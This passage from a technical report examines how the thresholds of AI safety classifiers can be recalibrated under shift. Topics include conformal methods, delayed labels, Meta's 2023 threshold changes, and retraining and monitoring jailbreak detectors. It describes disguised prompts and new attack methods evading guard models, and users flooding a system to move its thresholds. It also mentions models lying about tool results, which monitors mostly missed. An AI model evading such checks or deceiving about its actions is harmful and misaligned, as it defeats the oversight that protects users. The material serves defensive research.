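Raising the threshold in burst B serves all three aims, so staff who disagree about how much each kind of error matters can still agree to raise it. In burst A, they have to decide which aim matters most, preferably before the burst.

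### Recalibrating as labels arrive

The operator can learn the correction from new labels instead of estimating prevalence and applying one correction. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) updates the two numbers in Platt scaling, a multiplier and a constant, after every label. The prior-odds correction for burst A is the special case with a multiplier of 1 and a constant of 2.31, so online Platt scaling can learn it.

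In one of their simulations, the share of positive cases fell gradually from 95% to 5% over 6,000 cases. A model trained on the first 1,000 became less and less accurate, while the recalibrated version adapted well. In another simulation, the mix of inputs drifted until the original model's predictions were the opposite of the truth, and the method learned to reverse them. It helped less midway through the drift, when no change to the two numbers could fix the model's errors.

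The method guarantees that, for any data, its total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed pair of numbers, chosen in hindsight, by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. Log loss is a penalty that is largest for confident mistakes. The guarantee is less reassuring for a burst, because the best fixed pair for a quiet week followed by a weekend burst may fit neither period. The proof also assumes scores between 0.01 and 0.99, but most requests to the invented service score far below 0.01.

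Gupta and Ramdas add a step called calibeating, which groups forecasts into bins and replaces each forecast with a figure based on past outcomes in its bin. If 85% of past cases with forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive, the new forecast is 0.85. One version, which randomizes between neighboring bins, is calibrated in the long run even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. But old outcomes can slow the response to a burst. Suppose a bin of original scores holds 1,000 labels from quiet days, 30% of them harmful, and the true harmful share jumps to 81%. After 100 new labels, the bin's average would be only about 35%. Applying online Platt scaling first reduces this problem, because requests move to higher bins as their corrected scores rise.

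Both steps need a steady supply of labels for flagged and unflagged requests. Labels for flagged requests alone give no information about scores below the threshold, which matter most when the operator is considering lowering it.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction produces a set of plausible labels instead of a probability. For a safety classifier, the set can contain "harmful", "benign", both or neither, and the operator can send requests with both labels or neither to a reviewer. To build the sets, the operator takes many labeled requests from quiet days, measures how poorly each request's true label fits its score, and finds the level of misfit that 90% of them don't exceed. The set for a new request includes every label whose misfit doesn't exceed that level. If new requests come from the same distribution as the old ones, at least 90% of sets will contain the true label, a property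 called coverage.

Like overall accuracy, average coverage can be almost meaningless when harm is rare. Podkopaev and Ramdas discuss a version that avoids this problem by calculating a separate limit for each class. The limit for "harmful" comes only from harmful examples, so at least 90% of harmful requests have "harmful" in their set. They point out that this guarantee holds under any label shift and requires no estimate of prevalence or new labels. The drawbacks are that more sets contain both labels when the classes are hard to separate, and each class needs enough examples of its own.

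Their label-shift-weighted method keeps one pool of examples but weights each by the new share of its class divided by the old share. In burst A, harmful examples get a weight of 10 and benign ones 0.99. The method guarantees average coverage if the true shares are known. If they are estimated, the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data. In tests on wine-quality data, prediction sets built with estimated shares had slightly lower coverage than sets built with the true ones, but much better coverage than uncorrected sets. The method needs only unlabeled traffic from the burst, so it can start within minutes. It would fail in burst B, where the estimated prevalence is wrong and benign requests no longer have their usual scores.

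Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about the kind of shift but needs new labels. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the nominal error rate α, which sets the limit, after each case:

new α = old α + γ × (target error rate − error)

The error is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10% and a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers α by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss. If α falls below zero, the set includes every label and can't miss, so α can't drift far. The average error therefore approaches 10%, whatever the data. With these settings and a starting α of 10%, the average after *T* labels is within 181/*T* of the target.

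Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. For Fannie Mae, a fixed method failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed within the variation expected from chance. A larger step size adapts faster but can make the prediction sets swing between too large and too small.

An operator could use the same rule to control recall by counting only harmful requests and treating each missed one as an error. The bound would guarantee an average recall within five percentage points of 90% after 3,620 labeled harmful requests. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 3.6 million labels on a quiet day and 362,000 in burst A. Average recall might get close to 90% much sooner, but the guarantee would come too late to help with most bursts.

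*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream. If the number of harmful requests were the same every day, a system could catch all of them for nine days, miss all of them on the tenth and still reach an average recall of 90%. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, therefore measure how far coverage is from its target at each moment and add up the gaps. Their method discards old calibration data when it detects a change, and its total gap is close to the smallest that any method can achieve. But the proof assumes that cases are independent and that each true label arrives right after the prediction. Requests in a conversation are not independent, and their labels take much longer to arrive.

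### How late the labels can be

Gibbs and Candès assume that each label arrives before the next update. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, give a bound for a related method that updates whenever a label arrives. The part of the bound that depends on delay is:

(longest delay + 1) / total number of cases

The invented service receives about 417,000 requests an hour. For a two-day burst, this term would be about two percentage points if every label arrived within an hour and 50 points if labels took up to a day. For a one-day burst with labels that took up to a day, it would be 100 points, so the guarantee would rule nothing out.

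That bound also assumes that the operator eventually gets a label for every request, which is impossible at this volume. Wang and Simeone propose a method for operators who can wait for only a few labels at a time. It chooses at random which cases to follow and gives more weight to labels that had less chance of being collected. In theory, the number of labels pending at once needs to grow only with the logarithm of the total number of cases divided by the longest delay. However, this result limits only the expected error, and the error could be much larger in a single burst with few labeled harmful requests.

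*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyzes a fixed delay by splitting the updates into separate sequences. If labels arrive five steps late, the sixth setting depends on the result of the first, the seventh on the second, and so on, so each sequence learns from only a fifth of the labels. In the paper's simulations, the length of the delay relative to how long past information stayed relevant often mattered more than its absolute length, although how much more varied with the type of data. Labels that arrive six hours late could still be useful during the weeks before an election, but much less so after an attack, when the peak may pass within two days.

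Labels can also mislead if harmful and harmless requests take different amounts of time to label. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that late labels don't invalidate its error guarantee if, among other conditions, the delay is unrelated to the label. Reviewers could easily break this condition by clearing obviously harmless flags first and leaving difficult cases for a specialist. The early labels would then make the burst look milder than it was. The operator can avoid this by drawing a random batch and waiting until reviewers have labeled all of it.

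### An adaptation that failed silently

Leong's burst detectors raised alarms on every shifted stream. Leong also tested whether conformal prediction could adapt after an alarm without new labels. The method gave more weight to the calibration examples that most resembled the new traffic. To measure resemblance, Leong trained a simple model to distinguish old requests from new ones using their embeddings. Leong kept each weight between 0.1 and 10 and set the target coverage at 90%.

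For three of the four safety classifiers, the simple model separated old requests from new ones perfectly. It scored every calibration example as completely unlike the new traffic and gave each the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the method hardly adapted, but it still produced prediction sets without an error message. When the new traffic consisted of paraphrased harmful prompts, coverage for Llama Guard 3 was about 18% before the adjustment and 19% after it. Only DeBERTa improved substantially, from about 40% to 79%.

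Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a model trained on only a few hundred examples can separate almost any two groups of them. As a check, Leong randomly split embeddings of ordinary traffic from one classifier into two groups. The simple model was 94% accurate on the examples it was trained on but no better than chance on others.

Leong tried reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions for one kind of shift, jailbreak prompts from public collections, and this largely fixed the problem. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The failed reweighting had already raised ShieldGemma's coverage from 69.0% to about 76.5%, so the smaller embeddings added about 13 percentage points. ShieldGemma's weights became uniform again at 64 dimensions, and Llama Guard's did at 128.

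The higher coverage may have come with more sets that contained both labels, which Leong did not count. A system that always answers "harmful or benign" has perfect coverage but is useless. The experiment was also a poor test of a method designed for a change in the mix of requests, because the calibration examples were all benign and the new ones all harmful. The label-shift weights of Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid the difficulty with embeddings because they need only one number per class, but they would also fail if the calibration set had no harmful examples. An operator that uses either method should check that the weights vary as expected and trigger an alert if nearly all of them reach a limit.

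### Automatic changes or human approval

An automatic system can change the threshold in seconds, while a person may take hours to approve a change. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, tested a compromise in which software chooses the response but has to check the risk first. It labels a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is below a limit, the software can make cheap adjustments such as recalibration. Otherwise, it hands cases to a fallback such as human review and schedules a return to an earlier model or retraining. These are the results on medical images from several hospitals, with labels arriving 50 steps late:

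| Response to a shift | Safety violations | Steps to recover | Cost in assigned units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Constant automatic adaptation | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Controller without risk check | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Controller with risk check | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

The risk check improved both safety and recovery time. But the comparison doesn't show that automatic control is better than human approval, because nobody acted on the alarms in the alarm-only test. The test also used a single 20% limit on the overall error rate, whereas a safety classifier would need separate limits for misses and false flags.

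We can estimate the value of acting quickly from the invented service's costs. Lowering the threshold saves the equivalent of about 12,500 false flags an hour in burst A and wastes about 6,400 an hour in burst B. A rule that lowered the threshold after every alarm would therefore be beneficial overall if more than about a third of alarms came from bursts like A. But ten reviewers can tell the two bursts apart in about 25 minutes by labeling 500 flags. In burst A, the wait would let through about 140 harmful requests that the lower threshold would have caught. For most policies, avoiding the wrong change justifies the wait. It may not for a policy on nerve agents, or at night if no reviewers are on duty.

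One automatic threshold change can also trigger another. Suppose software lowers the threshold in burst A and flags rise to 239,500. If it then estimates prevalence using the old threshold's recall and false-positive rate, it gets 2.1% instead of 1% and lowers the threshold again. The operator can prevent this by always estimating prevalence at one fixed threshold, whatever threshold it uses for blocking. Users' reactions are harder to correct for. People whose requests are blocked may rephrase them and try again, which raises the number of harmful requests even if no more people mean harm.

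Users can also move the estimate on purpose. A group could send tens of thousands of harmless questions worded to trigger flags, so that a system with limited review capacity raised its threshold. If the threshold rose to the strict level on an otherwise quiet day, recall would fall from 90% to 60% and another 3,000 harmful requests would get through. A flood of obviously harmful requests could instead make the system lower its threshold and block legitimate users. Counting accounts instead of requests would make both attacks harder, but an attacker can open many accounts. Adaptive conformal inference guarantees the average error rate even against such an adversary, but the attacker could still choose when the errors happened.

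Leaving the threshold unchanged is a safer default than it may seem, because pure label shift doesn't change recall or the false-positive rate. The operator could let software adjust a first-stage threshold, where a false flag only leads to a second check, and require a person to approve changes to thresholds that block requests or restrict accounts.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong change

If the operator allows automatic changes, it can cap the size of each one. For example, it might let software double the assumed odds of harm at most once every half hour. The full correction for burst A, a factor of about ten, would then take four steps over 90 minutes. In burst B, reviewers would finish labeling their 500 flags before the second step, in time to cancel the change.

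The operator can also test a new threshold on logged traffic before using it, by applying it to the past hour's stored scores, counting the additional flags and having reviewers read a sample of them. Among 300 requests that only the lower threshold would flag, about 24 would be harmful in burst A and one in burst B. Tumu, Singh and Mangharam (2026) use a similar step in robotics in *AdaptNC*. They found that changing how a system scores its errors makes the old threshold temporarily wrong, so they replay recent observations with the new scores and reset the threshold before continuing. But logged traffic can't show how users will react to a new threshold, so the operator should apply it to a small share of live traffic first.

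Every threshold change should have an expiry time, when the old threshold returns unless someone renews the new one based on fresh labels. An operator that lowers its thresholds in an emergency, as Meta did after 7 October 2023, also has to decide when to raise them again. If the invented service kept its lower threshold after burst A ended, it would produce about 93,000 extra false flags a day to catch 800 more harmful requests. A 24-hour limit would suit a burst after an attack, while a change made for an election could last until the day after the vote, with a review every few days. Lamaakal and colleagues also require a minimum interval between major interventions, such as retraining, so that noisy estimates don't make a system repeatedly reverse its changes.

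## How Meta changed its classifier thresholds after 7 October 2023

The best-documented emergency change to classifier thresholds applied to social media posts, not requests to a language model. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lowered the scores at which its classifiers removed posts. The main source is the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions on individual posts and can overturn them. In December 2023, the Board decided two cases about the conflict in 12 days, its first under an expedited procedure.

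Classifier errors have different consequences on Meta's platforms and in a chatbot. A post that Meta misses can spread to a large audience, and a post that it wrongly removes may be news that others needed. A chatbot's mistake usually affects one user at first. But in both settings, lowering the threshold for flagging content reduces misses and increases false flags.

### Lower thresholds and fewer penalties

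In the first three days after the attack, Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of content. UPI (2023) reports that this was over seven times the daily rate of the previous two months. The total covers only Hebrew and Arabic, according to L'Orient Today's *Meta takes steps to remove Hamas related disinformation*. The total doesn't measure how much prevalence rose, because removals also increase when an operator lowers its thresholds or bans more material, and Meta did both that month.

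The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision says that Meta lowered the confidence threshold for violent and graphic content. The Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision says that Meta also lowered the thresholds for hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. The changes applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages.

Meta also used matching banks, which store videos that staff have found to break the rules so that software can remove copies. It removed these copies without issuing strikes, which are penalties that can lead to an account being restricted or suspended. Meta acknowledged at the time that it might remove some permitted posts by mistake, as FOX 7 Austin's *Meta ramping up efforts to remove posts containing violence, misinformation* reported.

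Meta told the Board that the lower thresholds were temporary. As of 11 December, 65 days after the attack, it had not restored the old ones.

### Two removals with different causes

In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed people, including children, lying injured or lifeless, and the caption condemned the attack. Meta's software removed the video without human review under a rule against showing internal organs outside a medical setting. When the user appealed, the software rejected the appeal, again without human review, because the classifiers had high confidence that the video broke the rule.

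After the Board selected the case, Meta said it couldn't tell whether any organs were visible. It added that even if they were, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness. Meta restored the post with a warning screen.

The Oversight Board says the lower threshold may have made such errors more likely. But if the video's score was high, the classifier might have removed it under the old threshold too. The automatic appeal decision was a separate failure, because it also relied on the classifier's confidence and so gave Meta no independent check on the removal. One mistake doesn't show that the scores were miscalibrated, since even a calibrated classifier is wrong about one in 20 of the posts it scores at 0.95.

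The other case concerned a video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta had put a copy in a matching bank, and its software removed a user's post of the same video. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta 'inappropriately removed' Hamas kidnapping videos, oversight board finds* attributes both removals to the lower thresholds, but the Board's account doesn't support this for the hostage video, and restoring the old thresholds would not have brought that post back.

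### The reported numbers

Neither decision gives the thresholds as numbers. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Meta lowered a threshold for offensive content from 80% to 40%, then to 25% in Palestinian areas when violent content kept coming from there. The original report, cited in a letter from Senator Warren's office, was published on 21 October 2023, and its headline refers to comments in the Palestinian territories.

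These thresholds may not be the ones the Board describes. The Board mentions posts from Israel and Gaza but no separate threshold for Palestinians, while Ynetnews also mentions results in Lebanon, Syria and Egypt. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* partly supports the press account. Leaked documents showed that Instagram toughened its moderation of Palestinians' comments, and a source said this happened within a week of the attack. Meta confirmed the measure, but the BBC gives no numbers. Reuters' *Meta says it's stepping up misinformation enforcement during Israel-Hamas war* (2023) describes another lowered threshold, for limiting the spread of borderline posts without removing them.

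If we treat the reported percentages as calibrated probabilities of a violation, we can calculate what would have justified each threshold. Meta may have lowered its threshold because it had come to see missed violations as worse. Or it may not have changed how bad it considered each kind of error, but violations had become more common, so a lower score now meant an 80% chance of a violation.

| Illustration: threshold | Relative costs that would justify it without a shift | Rise in the odds of a violation that would justify it at the old costs |
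|---|---|---|
| 80% | Wrongful removal 4 times as bad as a miss | None |
| 40% | Miss 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful removal | 6-fold |
| 25% | Miss 3 times as bad as a wrongful removal | 12-fold |

Ynetnews reports a five- to tenfold rise in comments, but it is unclear whether that means all comments or only offensive ones. If offensive comments rose that much while harmless ones stayed level, a threshold of 40% would be reasonable under label shift. If all comments rose equally, the odds that a given comment broke the rules would not have changed, and the lower threshold would need another justification.

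The 25% threshold is harder to assess. A Meta spokesperson said that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold to match its results elsewhere. A higher rate of violations in one region can justify a lower threshold, but Ynetnews also reports that Meta's systems had difficulty with the Palestinian dialect. If the classifier gave harmless comments in that dialect high scores, a lower threshold would hide many more of them, even if the remaining offensive comments fell to the same level as elsewhere. The BBC reports that a Meta engineer warned internally that the change could introduce a new bias against Palestinian users. Meta could have tested that concern with a separate calibration curve for comments in Palestinian Arabic.

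### Meta's reason and the Board's objection

Meta wanted to miss fewer violations but had too few reviewers for the surge. It automatically removed posts that scored above the threshold, so a lower threshold reduced the number of posts that depended on a reviewer. When flagged posts go to reviewers instead, limited review capacity usually favors a higher threshold, because every flag takes up a reviewer's time.

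Delay could also be dangerous, because Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were broadcasting videos of hostages and there were serious fears of live executions or torture. The Oversight Board accepted that removing all videos of identifiable hostages was necessary and proportionate at first. There is also some evidence of harm from weaker moderation. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a study of a later period when Meta relied less on automated systems. But the number of comments in the study's sample also grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, which may explain part of the increase.

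The Oversight Board objects that wrongful removals can endanger people too. Few journalists could enter Gaza and internet access was unreliable, so residents' posts were an important source of news. Removing them could hide information that people there needed to stay safe, as well as evidence of possible war crimes. The Board accepts exceptional temporary measures in a crisis, but it opposes erring on the side of removal for graphic posts that condemn or raise awareness of serious abuses. It considers withholding strikes helpful but insufficient, since this protects the user's account but doesn't restore the post.

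### Which surge would have justified the change

An operator that wants to minimize the total harm from errors should lower a threshold if violations have increased more than harmless posts with similar scores. Such an increase is plausible for hate speech and incitement, which earlier studies found to rise after some attacks, although speech against hate can rise as well. The case for lowering the threshold is weaker for graphic videos, because many people film injuries and deaths in wars to document them. This resembles burst B, the surge of harmless requests that look harmful. Meta therefore needed to decide separately for each of the four policies.

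A lower threshold for graphic content might have been right on 8 October but wrong five weeks later. The Oversight Board points out that by November the situation in Gaza no longer posed the same problem as in the first days, when attackers were using social media to broadcast their atrocities. If Meta had aimed to keep its false-positive rate constant, a surge in violations alone would have given it no reason to lower a threshold.

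Meta's lower thresholds would have been easier to defend if its systems had put warning screens on posts instead of removing them, because a mistaken screen does less damage than a mistaken removal. But the Board found that Meta's automated systems did not appear to be set up to apply screens to graphic videos that condemned violence or raised awareness. It also objected to Meta excluding posts behind such screens from recommendations, which reduced their reach.

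To judge Meta's change, we would need to know what share of the posts scoring between the old and new thresholds broke the rules. Reviewers could estimate that share to within about five percentage points by checking 400 of those posts, chosen at random. The Board had already asked Meta to publish the number of automated removals under each policy and the share that human reviewers later reversed, but those figures would leave out wrongful removals that never reached a reviewer.

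Outside evidence shows harm but can't establish the classifiers' error rates. Human Rights Watch found six patterns of wrongful restriction, each at least 100 times, in cases reported to it. Nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from these cases without knowing the number of correct removals. The BBC compared Facebook engagement in the year before the attack with the year after it. Engagement fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian news organizations, but rose by almost 37% for 20 Israeli ones and by nearly 100% for 30 Arabic-language ones based elsewhere. Neither a loss of interest in the war nor a general problem with Arabic therefore seems likely to explain the fall. But engagement also depends on recommendations and other measures, so the fall can't be attributed to the classifier thresholds. Meta denies deliberately suppressing any particular voice.

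More than a year after the attack, Meta told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes from the start of the war, but did not say when it had done so. The Board made no formal new recommendations in its decisions, and *Hostages Kidnapped from Israel*, Meta's response to one of them, promises no further updates on the case. In a final update on an earlier human rights review, Meta (2025) reports that since November 2024 a new system has sent Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors and help with surges. It also decided not to track the prevalence of hate speech against particular groups, citing limited resources. The update doesn't discuss the thresholds of October 2023.

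### When the rule changes too

While Meta was using lower thresholds, it also changed what counted as a violation. The Oversight Board gives the dates for videos of the hostages:

| Date in 2023 | Meta's rule |
|---|---|
| 7 October | Remove videos showing the moment of attack on visible victims, even if shared to condemn it |
| 13 October | Announce that a second policy also bans content that clearly identifies hostages |
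| About 20 October | Allow kidnapping videos shared for purposes such as news or condemnation, with a warning screen, but only from accounts on a special review list |
| 16 November | Extend the exception to all accounts, for new posts only |
| 5 December | Announce the exception publicly |

Meta made an exception to its rule because people had begun sharing the videos for different reasons. Families were using them to campaign for the hostages' release, and the Israeli government and news organizations were showing them to counter denial of the attack. The Board agreed with the exception but thought Meta had taken too long to introduce and announce it.

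This was concept shift, because the same video could be a violation on 15 November and permitted on 17 November. Suppose a classifier gave 1,000 such videos a score of 0.95, and 950 of them broke the old rule. If 900 of those 950 qualified for the new exception, only 50 would still be violations, so a score of 0.95 would now mean a 5% chance of a violation. The prior-odds correction can't fix this, because it would also change the scores of posts about fraud or bullying, to which the old rules still applied.

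An alarm based on scores would not detect the rule change either, because the videos and the classifier stayed the same. The old calibration data for the affected posts cannot be used until reviewers relabel them. Reviewers need each post's caption, account status and date, because the video alone no longer determines the label. The operator must also remove newly permitted videos from its matching banks, or software will keep enforcing the old rule whatever the classifier's threshold.

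### OpenAI's new limits on past attacks

A language model's operator can change its rules in the same way. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct attacks, for example by describing an attacker's weapons and where they came from, or compare the harm from different attacks in detail. Users can still ask about the effects on victims and how to recognize warning signs. According to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, OpenAI is concerned that some comparisons could add to an attacker's notoriety.

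In April, OpenAI had described training ChatGPT to distinguish questions about news or history from potentially dangerous conversations. The new limits on attack details apply whatever the user's reason for asking. If a classifier enforced them, a historian's request for a reconstruction would get the same label as a would-be attacker's, so curiosity alone could raise prevalence. Suppose 200,000 people asked the invented service for a prohibited reconstruction after watching a documentary about an old attack. Nearly all those requests would be benign under a rule based on intent, but under the new rule prevalence would rise from 0.1% to about 2.1%, even though no more people meant harm.

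Other parts of the policy make the label depend on more than the request. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* reports that ChatGPT may also be more cautious with apparently harmless questions if a user's recent chats contain warning signs. An operator with such rules would need to check calibration separately for teenagers and adults, and for users with and without those warning signs. Because OpenAI planned to introduce the safeguards over several weeks, the operator would also need to record with each label the rule that applied to that user at the time.

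OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. According to TecnoAndroid, the report will include data and anonymized examples. OpenAI has said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, but readers can't tell from that number alone how common threats are or how often its classifiers are wrong. The first edition will cover months under both the old and the new rules, so OpenAI would need to report the two periods separately for readers to distinguish a change in users' behavior from a change in policy.

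## Updating the classifier when the requests themselves are new

Score corrections and new thresholds work only if harmful requests score higher than benign ones. When they don't, the operator has to change the classifier itself. Suppose a viral trick brings the invented service 50,000 harmful requests in a made-up code, and they score just like benign requests. The classifier flags 0.5% of them, or 250. If the total stays at 10 million requests, the service gets 58,950 flags, the same number as on the quiet day, although recall has fallen from 90% to 15%. To catch half of the coded requests, the operator would have to lower the threshold until the classifier also flagged half of all benign requests, almost five million a day.

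### Finding harm among low scores

Since the flag rate stays flat, the first evidence has to come from reports or audits of low-scoring requests. People who send harmful requests have no reason to report them, so reports are more likely to come from victims or researchers who test the service.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labeled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7% unsafe. Bluesky's moderation system had caught only 12% of those unsafe posts. The researchers then labeled the 1,000 unflagged posts that most resembled posts Bluesky had moderated, and judged 34.6% unsafe. They did the labeling themselves, without expert moderators, so part of the gap may reflect disagreement about the rules.

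After a single user report, an operator could use the same kind of search to find the unflagged requests whose embeddings are closest to the reported one. In the Bluesky data, unsafe posts were about 13 times as common among the similar posts as among random ones. An operator can't estimate prevalence from the search results, because they are selected for their resemblance to a known example. The search also needs at least one such example to start from, so random audits remain necessary.

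Changing only the format of a harmful request can hide it from a classifier that would otherwise catch it. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard on 100 harmful prompts in plain language, and the classifier caught 72%. They then disguised the same prompts in three ways, and it caught 50%, 20% and 12%. With 100 prompts per group, these rates could be off by up to about ten percentage points, but the drops are much larger than that.

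### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests, dated from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

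The researchers then tried self-training, in which a detector produces its own training labels. Each week, the current version labeled the new requests, and they trained the next version on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct. Self-training cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining with correct labels for every request did no better, so human labeling added nothing after the first month.

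The way Piet and colleagues built the dataset probably made the drift more gradual, and real users may switch to new jailbreaks much faster than the simulated users did. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are samples from just 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked, so each prompt appears about 40 times on average. For each day, the researchers drew ten prompts and added a different harmful question to each. Each draw had an even chance of favoring prompts with many votes or prompts whose votes were rising fastest. Because votes accumulate, popular older prompts stay in the sample long after new ones arrive. The other 900 jailbreaks have real dates from forums and prompt-sharing sites.

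Jailbreaks also make up about 17% of the dataset, a far larger share than in normal traffic. At that prevalence and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the detector's flags are correct, so they make good training labels. If only 0.1% of requests were jailbreaks, about half of the same detector's flags would be wrong. On a quiet day, 85% of the invented classifier's flags are false. The experiment doesn't show whether self-training would work with so many wrong labels.

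### Why self-training fails on sudden changes

Self-training works when each week's jailbreaks resemble earlier ones closely enough for the current detector to recognize them. Training on those examples helps it recognize the next small variation. But if a completely new kind of request scores close to zero, the detector labels it benign, and the next version learns the same mistake from that label. On the invented service, the 50,000 coded requests would add 49,750 harmful examples to the training data, mislabeled as benign.

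Self-training was fragile even within the dataset. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| First training data and retraining interval | No retraining | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, then weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week, then weekly | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week, then monthly | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One month, then weekly, with most of the model frozen | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

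In the last three rows, a detector that learned from its own labels did slightly worse than one that was not updated. Piet and colleagues ran those tests only once, so the small differences could be due to chance, but true labels consistently gave better results. The last row is relevant to operators that use linear probes because that detector, like a probe, added a small classifier to a fixed language model.

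A harder test used two automated attack methods that were not in the dataset. The self-trained detector caught only 10% of the prompts that produced harmful answers for one method and 14% for the other. Piet and colleagues also built an active monitor, which checks whether a suspicious prompt's wording gets a model to answer other harmful requests. It caught 51% and 79% of the same two sets of prompts. The monitor doesn't depend on familiar wording, but its 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day on the invented service. It is therefore better suited to finding new examples for reviewers than to blocking requests.

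### Choosing examples for retraining

The requests that a classifier gets wrong are the most useful for retraining, but it can't label them correctly itself. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector on only the most uncertain half of its self-labeled data, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks instead of 99.8%. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also focused on difficult examples but used datasets with existing labels, so the classifier's mistakes didn't enter the training data.

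DriftGuard, a system for moderating toxic comments, monitors the overall wording, attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, its toxicity scores and the share of comments that are toxic but missed. A large enough change in any of these triggers an update. On later comments from the Civil Comments dataset, the measured change in overall wording reached 0.08, well below the limit of 0.30. But the share of comments with identity attacks had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and the share of toxic comments that the classifier missed by 1.2 points.

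This is good evidence for monitoring risky subgroups separately, such as the severe category that was hidden in the invented service's total flags. It is weaker evidence against monitoring overall wording, because Xin and colleagues chose the 0.30 limit themselves and a lower one might have caught the change. The two monitors that responded also relied on labels, which a live service would get only after a delay.

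Each update used 800 comments. The target mix was 35% toxic comments with low scores, 25% identity attacks that the classifier was likely to miss, 25% harmless comments with high scores and 15% uncertain cases. The harmless comments help prevent the classifier from learning to flag everything. The updates used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so frequent retraining takes less computation.

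Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be difficult for classifiers. However, the updated classifiers had their thresholds retuned to reach 85% recall on the new data, while the original classifier kept its old threshold. Based on the reported accuracy and recall, the false-positive rate stayed at about 21% on Civil Comments, so that improvement seems real. On DynaHate, the rate rose from about 63% to 71%, so part of the gain came from flagging more text overall.

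Updates with 800 random comments, half of them toxic, raised recall less, to 85.0% and 81.7%. But the figures for those updates imply that the test set had a different proportion of toxic comments, so the comparison is unreliable. The experiments are stronger evidence for retraining on labeled examples of the new traffic than for this particular mix of training examples.

### Detecting unfamiliar requests

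Another approach is to add an out-of-distribution detector, which measures how different a conversation is from the training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on a deliberately narrow dataset, then tested them on seven kinds of failure it left out. Most involved bad behavior by the AI model, such as lying about whether a tool had worked, but one involved jailbreaks.

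The researchers tested two main measures of unfamiliarity. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a conversation's internal activations are from those of typical safe conversations, adjusted for how much safe conversations normally vary. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. They added a weighted version of these measures to the guard model's score. They chose the largest weight that didn't reduce recall on familiar harmful conversations, so they didn't use the new failures for tuning.

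| Share caught at 1% false positives on familiar safe conversations | Familiar harm | Jailbreaks | Average of seven new failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 90.8% | 46.3% | 38.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 64.7% | 44.8% |
| With both measures | 91.1% | 70.0% | 45.7% |

The gain for jailbreaks is substantial, but the combined monitors still missed more than half of the new failures on average. No method caught even 20% of the cases of insecure code or of deception about tools. When the researchers trained a guard model on six of the failures and tested it on the seventh, the more varied training set clearly helped with some failures but made little difference for most.

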